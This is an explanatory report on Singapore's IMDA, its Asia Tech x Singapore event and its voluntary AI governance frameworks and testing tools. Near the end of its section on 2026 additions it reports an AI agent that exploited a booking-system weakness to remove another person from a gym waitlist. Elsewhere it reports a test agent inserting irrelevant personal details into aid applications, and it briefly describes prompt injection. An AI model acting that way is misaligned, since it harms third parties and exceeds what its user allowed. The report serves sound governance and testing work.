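# IMDA as host of Asia Tech x Singapore and as Singapore's AI governance agency

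## What are IMDA and Asia Tech x Singapore, and who runs them?

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the Singapore government agency that develops and regulates the country's technology and media sectors. It writes most of Singapore's guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) and builds software for testing AI systems. Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) is an annual technology event that IMDA has organised since 2021 with Informa, a British events company, and the support of the Singapore Tourism Board. Ministers, officials and technology executives meet at its summit, and companies show their products at a trade exhibition elsewhere in the city. Ng Cher Pong has led IMDA since 1 November 2025. His predecessor, Lew Chuen Hong, led it for five years, during which ATxSG began and IMDA developed much of its AI work.

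### Legal form and powers

IMDA is a statutory board, a public body that Parliament creates by a separate law. It has its own board and chief executive, and answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information until 2024. Josephine Teo is the minister.

The government formed IMDA in 2016 by merging the Info-communications Development Authority and the Media Development Authority. The minister at the time told Parliament on 15 January that the two would become one regulator because technology was bringing their sectors together, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law (2016). The Government Chief Information Office, which had been part of the Info-communications Development Authority, became a separate organisation. IMDA (2016) announced its launch on 30 September, and most of its founding law, the *Info-communications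 Media Development Authority Act 2016*, took effect the next day, according to Singapore Statutes Online.

Tan Kiat How, a former chief executive of IMDA who is now a senior minister of state at MDDI, recalled in his *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading* (2026) why IMDA was set up to cover both telecoms and media. The lines between producing, carrying and consuming content had begun to blur, so the two industries should have a "single regulator and industry developer". IMDA has therefore both regulated and developed them since it opened.

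*Ng Cher Pong*, the chief executive's speaker profile for Asia Tech x Singapore 2026, lists four roles that IMDA gives itself. As an economic developer, it creates jobs, invests in research, including AI research, and helps start-ups grow. As a "progressive regulator", it looks after digital infrastructure and works towards a trusted data and AI ecosystem. As a "social leveller", it promotes digital inclusion, and as a "digital diplomat", it tries to influence international rules on technology.

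IMDA's binding powers lie outside AI, so the word "regulator" can mislead here. In telecoms it works under the Telecommunications Act, which covers licensing, competition and consumer matters. In media, the Broadcasting Act and the Newspaper and Printing Presses Act determine who holds a licence or permit, and IMDA's own Act adds rules on competition and consumer protection. To show how such powers are useful, Tan gave an example from 2015, when the telecoms regulator quickly issued a direction forbidding providers to change a customer's price or terms for the worse during a lock-in period. It wrote the rule into its code of practice afterwards. The Bill Tan presented on 6 May 2026 would give IMDA the same quick remedy in the media sector. It would also require IMDA's approval before anyone acquires 30% or more of a regulated media company.

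Personal data is the other area where IMDA can compel compliance. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is part of IMDA, enforces the Personal Data Protection Act and can take action against private organisations.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. IMDA's guidance is voluntary. A company that ignores the Model AI Governance Framework, the agency's series of guides for organisations that use AI, breaks no law, though data protection law still covers any personal data its system handles. IMDA's *Acts and Regulations* includes legislation on spam and electronic signatures but no AI statute. In September 2026 Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" keep passengers safe. She wrote that AI would need similar arrangements in time, but that its safeguards were still taking shape and required more research and testing. The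 headline of AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) presents this as a proposal to regulate, but the article mentions no Bill or date.

A board of six to twenty members sits above the chief executive, according to the Act as quoted by Legal Wires, a legal analysis site. In December 2025, the Singapore Government Directory's *Chairman/CEO's Office* listed Russell Tham as chairman. Tham comes from Temasek, the state-owned investment company, and many other board members have also come from business. An older membership list from Lew's time, IMDA's *Our Board of Directors*, includes executives of Amazon Web Services, the insurer Prudential Singapore, the online marketplace Carousell and several investment firms, along with a few senior officials.

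### Asia Tech x Singapore

The event began with an agreement of 25 November 2020, before it had a name, between IMDA, the Singapore Tourism Board and Informa Tech, Informa's technology arm. Asia Tech x Singapore's *IMDA, STB, Informa Tech Partner to Launch Flagship Tech Event for Asia* (2020) calls the agreement a "Memorandum of Intent", while the Singapore Tourism Board (2020) described it as a one-year memorandum of understanding. The board said it wanted to use Informa's networks to create and grow business events in Singapore. It also wanted to strengthen the country's standing as a "thought leader in the digital space", with a platform for discussing new policies and regulations.

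The partners built Asia Tech x Singapore on two existing events, Singapore's Smart Nation Innovation Week and Informa's trade show ConnecTechAsia. The first edition ran from 13 to 16 July 2021. According to IMDA's *Inaugural Asia Tech x Singapore Event Convenes Leaders across Governments and Businesses* (2021), the agency planned a hybrid of online sessions and meetings at the Marina Bay Sands hotel and expected 3,000 attendees. It is unclear how much of the event took place in person, because Informa and the Tourism Board both called the next edition, from 31 May to 3 June 2022, the first physical one. IMDA (2022) expected around 10,000 attendees at that edition.

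On 8 January 2026 Informa Festivals, the part of Informa that now runs the event, announced that it and IMDA would keep organising ATxSG together for another three years. Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxSG Renews Strategic Partnership With IMDA to Accelerate Asia's Digital Future* (2026) reports that Yvonne Lim, the IMDA official in charge of the event, described this as formalising a five-year relationship. The partners named AI, space, quantum technology and next-generation connectivity as their priorities.

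IMDA and Informa divide the work by audience. IMDA hosts ATxSummit, which is invitation-only. Informa runs ATxEnterprise, a trade exhibition and conference where anyone in the industry can register; visitor registration was free in 2022. ATxEnterprise combines long-running shows such as BroadcastAsia and CommunicAsia with newer ones such as The AI Summit Singapore. The other segments have changed over the years. In 2022 IMDA also hosted an AI conference, ATxAI, and Informa ran a segment for start-ups, ATxImpact. IMDA's publicity for 2026 includes a third segment, ATxInspire, which is not in Informa's renewal notice.

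The 2026 summit took place on 20 and 21 May at the Capella hotel. President Tharman Shanmugaratnam was the guest of honour at a gala dinner the evening before. In its advance release, PR Newswire's *ATxSummit 2026 Brings Global Leaders to Singapore to Chart AI's Future* (2026), IMDA promised more than 4,000 leaders from over 50 countries. The scheduled speakers included the president of the World Bank Group, the secretary-general of the OECD, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and executives of OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA. IMDA also planned more than 25 workshops, showcases and intergovernmental round tables, as well as a closed-door forum for over 100 technology leaders, investors and officials.

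ATxEnterprise ran from 20 to 22 May at the Singapore Expo, a convention centre. The same release, published before the event, gave figures of 700 exhibitors and 450 speakers. Afterwards the organisers reported more than 120,000 "business interactions", with 55% of exhibitors and speakers coming from abroad, in PR Newswire's *ATxEnterprise 2026 Signals Southeast Asia's Shift from AI Experimentation to Enterprise Deployment* (2026). One visitor can have many interactions, so the interaction count is a poor measure of attendance and cannot be compared with the 10,000 people expected in 2022.

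Little has been published about the event's finances. Neither the announcements of the 2020 memorandum nor the 2026 renewal notice gives a budget, the state's contribution, sponsorship prices or how IMDA and Informa share costs and income. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much technology companies pay towards an event that their regulator hosts. The Tourism Board's commercial interest is clearer. On the day the 2026 summit opened, the Board announced a separate three-year partnership with Informa that will bring three new trade events to Singapore, none of them about AI. Singapore Tourism Board's *Singapore Raises the Bar for Global Business Events* (2026) states the larger aim of raising yearly receipts from business events from S$2.3 billion in 2025 to S$4.5 billion by 2040.

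IMDA has a permanent office for the event, the Asia Tech x Programme Office, within its International Group. IMDA lists the group under Timothy Chin, an assistant chief executive. Yvonne Lim directs the office. She also heads Digital Industry Singapore, the government's liaison office for technology companies, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yvonne Lim*. She is therefore responsible for both the state's main technology event and its relations with many of the companies that attend.

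### The chief executives and the data protection commissioner

Tan Kiat How became chief executive on 1 January 2017 and had to lead the merger. He was also commissioner of the PDPC, where he moved data protection from prescriptive compliance towards accountability and guided work on the first Model AI Governance Framework, according to MCI's *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020), a notice from the ministry under its earlier name. Singapore's AI guidance therefore began in the data protection commission, under an official who was also responsible for developing the industry.

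Lew Chuen Hong took over on 20 June 2020. He had been Chief of Navy until that year and had joined IMDA only in May, as deputy chief executive for development. He had earlier directed the trade ministry's research and enterprise division, which was closer to his new work. Lew also became PDPC commissioner and held both offices until the end of October 2025.

MDDI's *New Chief Executive Appointments in the Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2025) credited Lew with amending the Personal Data Protection Act so that companies could make better use of data, with "pioneering AI Governance", and with working with industry through the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to develop AI testing tools with companies and open-source programmers. It also praised IMDA for growing ATxSG into an international platform. This was a farewell notice that listed only successes and hardly separated Lew's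 own decisions from his staff's work. "Pioneering" is also generous, because the first framework appeared under Tan. The dates are firmer evidence of Lew's role in ATxSG, since IMDA signed the memorandum for the event five months after he arrived and the first five editions all fell within his term.

Ng Cher Pong succeeded him on 1 November 2025. Ng had led the National Library Board for almost six years and before that was the founding chief executive of SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency for adult training. Like Lew, he is a career public servant who came to technology policy from another field. Ng was still chief executive in September 2026, when AsiaOne quoted his speech at a meeting of the two main international standards bodies. He called standards the "quiet infrastructure" behind trust in technology and a "launchpad for rapid adoption and scaling".

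At first Ng also inherited the post of data protection commissioner. That arrangement ended on 1 April 2026, when Denise Wong became commissioner, as IMDA announced in PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). Wong had been deputy commissioner since July 2023 and now oversees all the commission's regulatory and enforcement decisions. For the first time since Tan's appointment in 2017, the head of IMDA is not also the head of the privacy regulator. The separation is partial, since Wong remains an assistant chief executive of IMDA. (Her and Ng's speaker profiles for the May 2026 summit still carried the old titles.)

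### The units that work on AI

Wong's part of the agency, the Data Innovation and Protection Group, produces most of IMDA's AI policy. IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection* lists three areas of work for the group: AI and data innovation, the development of the surrounding industry, and the PDPC. The commission has one division for policy and technology and another for consumer services and investigation. Lee Wan Sie leads the group's AI cluster. In October 2025 IMDA listed her as cluster director for AI governance, and by June 2026 the Singapore Government Directory's *AI Governance & Safety* listed her as cluster director for AI governance and safety.

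The group has both promotional and regulatory duties. Asia Tech x Singapore's profile, *Denise Wong*, describes her remit as writing governance policy on AI and data, promoting industry adoption of AI, and building particular AI capabilities in Singapore. She is also responsible for enforcement under the data protection law.

The BizTech Group does IMDA's engineering. Singapore Government Directory's *BizTech Group* still listed Ong Chen Hui as the group's head in November 2026. A year earlier, IMDA described the group as containing laboratories, an engineering cluster and offices for technology policy, emerging technologies and business. Ong developed AI Verify, IMDA's framework and software for checking an AI system against governance principles, and Project Moonshot, a tool for evaluating generative AI. She chairs the AI Verify Foundation. According to her biography in Singapore International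 Cyber Week's *Speaker*, she also launched the national research programme behind SEA-LION and MERaLiON, two families of language models.

An organisation chart from Lew's years, IMDA's *Our Senior Management*, places both groups on the development side of the agency, in the Digital Economy and Data Wing with Kiren Kumar, the deputy chief executive for development. The officials responsible for telecoms and media rules appear in another wing, Connectivity Development and Regulation. Several names on the chart are out of date, and the wings may have changed since, but Kumar was still a deputy chief executive in May 2026.

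IMDA also relies on Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which it appointed in June 2022 to set up the Digital Trust Centre, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The national centre researches technologies such as privacy protection. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government research funder, committed S$50 million to it over five years. Lam Kwok Yan, an NTU professor, directs the centre. It aims to advance research, train specialists and grow a Singapore industry in trust technology, according to Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*.

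On 22 May 2024 IMDA made this centre the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre holds this second role in partnership with IMDA, and the institute has no regulatory powers of its own. The institute's *About Us* page describes IMDA as the responsible government agency, which develops baseline policy, represents the institute to other governments and their safety institutes, and shares the technical work with the Digital Trust Centre.

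Much of that work concerns languages other than English, in which a model's safeguards may fail unnoticed. The Singapore team translated safety benchmarks with Japan's institute and worked with Canada's to study whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. It worked with South Korea's institute to examine whether AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user, leak data during routine jobs. Singapore's institute also studies AI's effects on people, such as emotional dependency.

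IMDA officials hold senior posts at the institute. Wong is co-director and Lee is head for policy, according to AI Standards Hub's *Wan Sie Lee*.

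## What do IMDA's AI governance instruments ask for, and how do they work?

IMDA's voluntary frameworks advise organisations on managing AI, and its testing tools help them check whether a particular system behaves as intended. The frameworks came first, and IMDA has added a version for each new type of AI that companies have adopted.

### The frameworks of 2019, 2020 and 2024

The first Model AI Governance Framework appeared on 23 January 2019 and the second edition on 21 January 2020. Both are based on the principles that AI systems should be human-centric and their decisions explainable, transparent and fair. IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore* summarises their guidance in four areas: companies should give staff clear roles and training, decide how closely a person should be involved in each AI-assisted decision, reduce bias in their data and models, and explain their AI policies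 to users. The second edition gave more attention to robustness and to whether results can be reproduced. A companion guide, to which more than 60 organisations contributed, helps companies compare their practices with the framework.

In 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published a version for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Its nine areas include training data, incident reporting, independent testing, security and tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Much of this is work for model developers and governments, so the 2024 version gives ordinary companies less practical guidance than the 2020 edition.

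### The framework for agentic AI

The newest framework is far more practical and covers AI agents, which can alter a database or send a payment by mistake. Josephine Teo announced it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. The current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

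IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can choose its own way to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. A company can restrict either. IMDA's advice has four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and preparing the people who will use the agent.

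A retailer might want an agent to answer customers' questions from its records, correct their addresses and issue refunds. It would first decide whether to use an agent at all, since a conventional program with fixed rules does some jobs better. It would then consider how much harm an error could do and how likely one is. An error can do more harm if the agent can access personal data, change records or take actions that are hard to reverse. Errors are more likely if the task is complex, if the agent has wide discretion or if it comes from a vendor and the retailer cannot inspect it. Exposure to outside material also makes errors more likely, because an attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection).

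The retailer next limits what the agent can reach. IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. Here the agent might be allowed to read the current customer's record and change the address field, but nothing more. It should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and its permissions should not exceed those of the person who authorises it. The retailer should enforce these limits in software. An instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker, because an attacker may get around it or the agent may stop following it. This is probably the most useful advice in the document for a company new to agents.

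In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The retailer might likewise let its agent correct addresses, require approval for refunds and leave account deletions to staff.

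IMDA holds the deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent accountable for what it does. In the retailer's case, senior managers would decide what the agent may be used for and which data it may see. The product team would build, test and monitor the agent, and the security team would set its protections and try to break them. Employees would follow the usage rules and report faults. If a vendor supplies the agent, the contract should cover security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the retailer should reconsider whether it can accept the risk, or give the agent less to do.

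These are suggestions about how to organise a company. Ordinary law still determines who compensates a customer whose data leaks. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are legally accountable for what their agents do.

People must also approve certain actions before the agent takes them. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible steps and for unusual behaviour. The retailer's agent, for example, might need approval to issue a large refund or to open a record unrelated to the customer's question. Each request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If nobody is available to answer, the system should refuse the action.

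Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people come to trust a system that is usually right and tire of its requests. IMDA therefore recommends measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. A low overrule rate or quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the agent is good. The retailer would need to recheck a sample of decisions to know which.

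Before launch, the retailer should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows company policy, recovers from errors and calls the right tools with the right inputs and permissions. It should repeat the tests, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. City Developments Limited, a property company, also worried that its internal agent might leak data between users. The testing firm Knovel Engineering tested the agent using seven user accounts and four areas of company data. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked indirectly about subjects those accounts weren't allowed to access, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. The retailer could do the same with two customers' accounts.

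An agent can also disclose data it is allowed to read. Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent put irrelevant personal details into the application. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes judged these details relevant or assumed it had to include everything it was given. Access controls would not have caught this, since the agent was allowed to see the data.

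IMDA advises launching gradually after testing. The retailer might begin with trained staff and read-only access, keep logs that nobody can delete, and set alerts for events such as repeated attempts to open forbidden records. It should review the system again when it changes the model or the tools. It should tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Staff who work with the agent need training in its common failures and enough practice at the underlying job to take over when it breaks down.

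The framework sets no pass marks, so each company must judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and two companies could follow the same steps and reach different answers. The case studies are weak evidence that the controls work, because most come from the companies that built or used the systems. Dayos, for example, reports a saving of US$121,000 a year in licence fees but does not give its agent's error rate. The text is also still changing. In October 2026 Tan Kiat How said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

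### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

Companies can use AI Verify to gather evidence about their own AI systems. IMDA released it for an international pilot in May 2022 and made it open source in 2023. It covers 11 governance principles, including transparency, safety, fairness, accountability and human oversight.

The original software could measure only three of these principles directly, and only for conventional models that classify things or predict numbers. Its fairness tests compare a model's results across groups of people. Its explainability tests estimate how much each input influenced a prediction, and its robustness tests alter the inputs to see whether the predictions stay accurate. For the other principles, a company answers questions about its procedures and cites documents as evidence. A good answer shows that a procedure exists, but not necessarily that staff follow it. The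 fairness results also depend on which groups and which measure of fairness the company chooses.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need different tests because their output is free text. Project Moonshot added two methods for them, benchmarking and red-teaming. A benchmark sends a fixed set of prompts to a model or application and scores the answers. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a failure, for example by persuading a chatbot to reveal confidential data. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run a benchmark. The user selects an application, enters the key that gives Moonshot access to it, and picks a test, such as one for data disclosure.

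That test belongs to a set based on IMDA's guidelines for applications built on language models. The set covers hallucination (false statements presented as fact), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. Version 1.0 of the guidelines, which IMDA issued in January 2026, covers five risks. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* also discusses how to decide what score is good enough and how much testing a given use requires, but it doesn't set a universal pass mark either.

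Neither AI Verify nor Moonshot can prove that a system is safe. A good score shows only that the system handled the test cases on the day it was tested. Standard benchmarks also don't cover a company's own documents, customers or rules. For example, a hospital's summarising tool could pass every test for offensive language and still leave out a diagnosis.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot and Sandbox

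IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how specialists test generative AI in real use. They brought together 17 organisations that had deployed or built applications, and 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 were from Singapore and the rest were from eight other jurisdictions. Each application had to use a language model or a similar model and be live or intended for launch. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

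The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) reports that nine of the pilot's applications were in full production, seven were in trial use and one was still in testing. They included an airport chatbot, an assistant for anti-money-laundering work and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person checking the output as part of the workflow. Only three used a language model to direct an agent, so the pilot provides little evidence about agents.

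Deployers were most concerned about accuracy, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Ready-made benchmarks helped little with accuracy, and testers mostly used them for general risks such as harmful content. They had to write their own test cases for the other risks, and in 13 of the 17 projects they found it hard to obtain or generate suitable data.

Judging the answers was also difficult. Human experts are reliable but slow, so in most projects the testers used another language model as a judge. (The number of such projects is 13 in the report's table and 14 in its text.) A model can judge thousands of answers quickly, but it may make mistakes that nobody notices. The foundation concluded that experts must write careful instructions for the model and compare its scores with their own.

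The work at Changi General Hospital shows why expert knowledge matters. The hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how often a patient should return for checks. A general score for summary quality might weight every fact equally, although one wrong fact, such as the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy, can make the whole summary useless. Softserve, the testing firm, therefore checked the extracted facts separately against a doctor's version and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether they led to the correct recommendation. The foundation recommends such checks inside the system for high-stakes uses and considers them necessary for agents.

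The pilot was small, with many projects taking 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks and most testers using a few hundred test cases. IMDA and the foundation also chose not to see the test results. This may have made companies more willing to take part, but it means the report cannot show how many of the 17 applications performed well. The report provides evidence about how to test applications, but almost none about how safe these ones were.

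The Global AI Assurance Sandbox turned the pilot into a continuing service. It gives companies practical guidance and introduces them to specialist testers, as in the City Developments case. IMDA also wants it to inform future testing standards and help build a market for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems so that others can trust them. The Edge Singapore reported that the Sandbox had tested 30 applications by about May 2026.

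### The additions of 2026

IMDA introduced its Chatbot Info Card in July 2026 and announced three initiatives on 14 October. One was a starter kit for testing agents, the area the pilot had covered least. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the kit has four steps: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and the agent's logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit and drew on work by the Sandbox and the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

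The kit's main advance is that testers examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. The Straits Times article *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that they check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. A test of the answer alone would pass the retailer's agent if it gave a customer the right delivery date after searching through ten other customers' records.

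At the launch, Ng Cher Pong described a real case in which a user in Australia asked an AI agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list.

The second initiative was the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the AI Verify Foundation runs. Businesses had found it hard to identify capable testers because nobody had defined what made an AI testing firm qualified, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The foundation assesses a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and expects it to commit to doing business in Singapore. It charges no fee. Accreditation lasts one year, after which the firm must reapply.

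The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed as testers in the 2025 pilot, and Resaro was one of the foundation's nine premier members in July 2025. The foundation therefore had direct experience of the firms' work before it assessed them, but it was also less independent of them than an outside body would have been.

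Accreditation applies to the tester and does not certify any AI system. It covers a defined set of testing skills, and Ng said an accredited firm cannot necessarily test every type of AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that a test covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing, not later changes to the system. The criteria published before the launch named the January starter kit for language-model applications as an example of the standard for judging a firm's skill. A company that wants an agent tested should therefore ask what a firm's accreditation covers.

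The third initiative, the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, concerns cyberattacks that use AI. It brings together more than 20 leaders and experts from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI. According to AsiaOne, the taskforce's report, with practical guidelines, is expected in the first half of 2027.

### How many organisations use them

The available figures mostly count participants. IMDA reported that more than 50 companies joined the AI Verify pilot that began in 2022. By July 2025, the AI Verify Foundation had nine premier members and more than 180 general members. A member may support the foundation without testing a system, and a company can download the open-source software without joining. The Sandbox's 30 applications are firmer evidence because each was tested, but 30 is a small number for a programme that aims to create a market. None of these figures measures how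 many companies follow the Model AI Governance Framework, and those that do have no duty to report it.

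## How does IMDA use the summit for its policy work?

IMDA's AI guidance is voluntary, so the agency has to persuade companies to use it, and it does much of this at ATxSG. All six editions have included an announcement on AI governance or digital trust. Some of these were new launches, while others presented again, or revised, something IMDA had already launched elsewhere.

### The record by edition

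| Date | Item | New at the event? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2021 | S$50 million digital trust programme | Yes |
| 1 June 2022 | Digital Trust Centre | Yes, but probably with the money announced in 2021 |
| 1 June 2022 | AI Verify and its international pilot | No, launched in Davos a week earlier |
| 7 June 2023 | AI Verify Foundation, open-source AI Verify and a discussion paper on generative AI | Yes |
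| 30 May 2024 | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Final text only, after a draft in January |
| 31 May 2024 | Project Moonshot | Yes, as a test version |
| 28 May 2025 | Singapore Consensus on AI safety research | No, it came from a conference in April |
| 29 May 2025 | Findings of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, and an early testing starter kit | Yes |
| 20 May 2026 | Agentic AI framework, version 1.5 | A revision of the text launched in Davos in January |
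| 20 May 2026 | White paper on AI agents with Google | Yes, from tests that began in August 2025 |

In 2021 Josephine Teo announced that IMDA and the National Research Foundation would invest S$50 million over five years in privacy technology, digital identity and testing (IMDA, *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years*, 2021). A year later she launched the Digital Trust Centre with S$50 million from the same funders (IMDA, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, 2022). This was very likely the same money, since the sum, funders and purposes all match.

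Minister Josephine Teo unveiled AI Verify at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and IMDA's *SG launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) carries a Davos dateline of 25 May. At ATxSG on 1 June, she announced an international pilot with a wider group of companies. The pilot was hardly new, since the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) had already invited organisations to take part. Teo misremembered the launch in her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025* (2025), saying that AI Verify "was launched at ATx in 2022".

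The launches of 2023 and 2024 have a better claim to the event. Teo announced the AI Verify Foundation at the ATxAI conference, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). In 2024 Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, released the final framework for generative AI, as PR Newswire (2024) reported on 30 May. IMDA had consulted the public on a draft from 16 January to 15 March, according to Lim and Seah (2024), in *Singapore finalises model governance framework for generative AI*. Teo launched Project Moonshot the next day. (The event's own list of releases, kept by Asia Tech x Singapore, wrongly places Heng's announcements in June 2023.)

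IMDA has launched several of its best-known instruments in Davos rather than at the summit. It released the original Model AI Governance Framework there in 2019 and the second edition in 2020, as EDB noted, before ATxSG existed. But it also launched AI Verify there in 2022, only a week before its own event, and the agentic framework in 2026. Davos presumably offers Singapore an audience it cannot yet gather at home.

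### The agentic framework from January to May 2026

IMDA published the agentic framework twice in four months, so it is possible to see what the summit contributed. IMDA wrote the first version with comments from government bodies and companies. When Teo announced it in Davos on 22 January, MDDI called it a "living document" and asked for feedback and for case studies of organisations deploying agents responsibly. Companies sent these in over the following months. On 20 May IMDA issued version 1.5, and Teo told the summit that the government was updating the framework "today" (*Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, 2026).

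More than 50 organisations contributed to the revision, including Amazon Web Services, DBS, Google and Salesforce, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports more than 60 companies. Neither figure shows how much each organisation contributed, and a company that sent a short comment may count the same as one that wrote a case study. IMDA names 13 organisations as sources of case studies, including the banking group OCBC, the payments company Ant International, the Chinese technology company Tencent, and GovTech, the Singapore government's digital services agency.

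Their contributions were specific enough to be useful to other companies. Tencent described a coding agent that asks for approval before it edits files or uses outside tools, and explains complicated commands in plain English so that the engineer knows what to approve. GovTech explained how it introduced coding assistants in stages, starting with its own employees and low-risk systems, and blocking external tools until it had built central logging and monitoring.

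Rajesh Sreenivasan, who heads the technology practice at the law firm Rajah & Tann Singapore, contributed some of the new text. The firm then published a note, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), strongly encouraging businesses to engage early with the framework.

The summit gave IMDA a deadline and a prominent occasion for publication, but had little to do with the drafting. IMDA has not said that it timed the revision for the summit, but it dated version 1.5 to the day of Teo's speech and updated the document again 16 days later. Meeting the date may therefore have mattered more to IMDA than finishing the text. The summit also let IMDA thank contributors in front of ministers, customers and competitors.

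The history of AI Verify offers better evidence of recruitment. Ten organisations tested the first version or commented on it before its launch in 2022. At least five of them (DBS, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines) were members of the AI Verify Foundation when Teo announced it at the following year's event. By the 2024 event, a sixth, Amazon Web Services, had become a premier member, and the foundation reported that its membership had doubled to more than 120, according to IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024). IMDA had recruited the early testers before the event, which then gave them something public to join. It is harder to tell how many later members joined because of the event.

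IMDA also makes policy announcements outside the May summit. Three weeks after the 2026 summit, it announced a partnership with Microsoft on the safety of the most advanced AI, as reported in CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). On 20 July it published guidelines for the Chatbot Info Card, which is meant to help consumers use generative AI chatbots, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026). A three-year agreement followed two days later with IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, to expand training in both fields, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA-IAPP pact expands AI governance training* (2026).

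The launches of 14 October were more important than any of these. MDDI had said in January that IMDA was writing guidance on testing agents. The guidance came out in October, not at the May summit, along with the scheme for accrediting testers and the taskforce on AI-enabled cyberattacks. A company about to deploy an agent would probably find a testing method and a list of qualified testers more useful than another set of case studies.

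### Ministers, small states and scientists

The summit gives IMDA access to people whose cooperation it needs. For the ATxAI conference of 31 May 2024, IMDA's *ATxAI* listed the prime minister of Lithuania, a German state secretary, Microsoft's head of responsible AI and the chair of the main international committee on AI standards. One panel included the heads of the American and Japanese AI safety institutes, a vice president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and IMDA's Ong Chen Hui. Few events put American officials and Chinese AI researchers on the same safety panel, and Singapore's good relations with both countries help explain why this one could.

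Such meetings can lead to practical work. Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, was on the programme that day. IMDA announced the same day that MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation had signed a memorandum of intent to build a common set of safety benchmarks. Foreign officials also report the launches back home. Max Fong, of the Singapore office of Japan's science and technology agency, wrote about Moonshot in *Singapore Launches Latest AI Evaluation Toolkit Project Moonshot at ATxSummit 2024* (2024). Fong reported that more than 4,000 people took part in that year's summit, in person and online, up from about 2,500 the year before.

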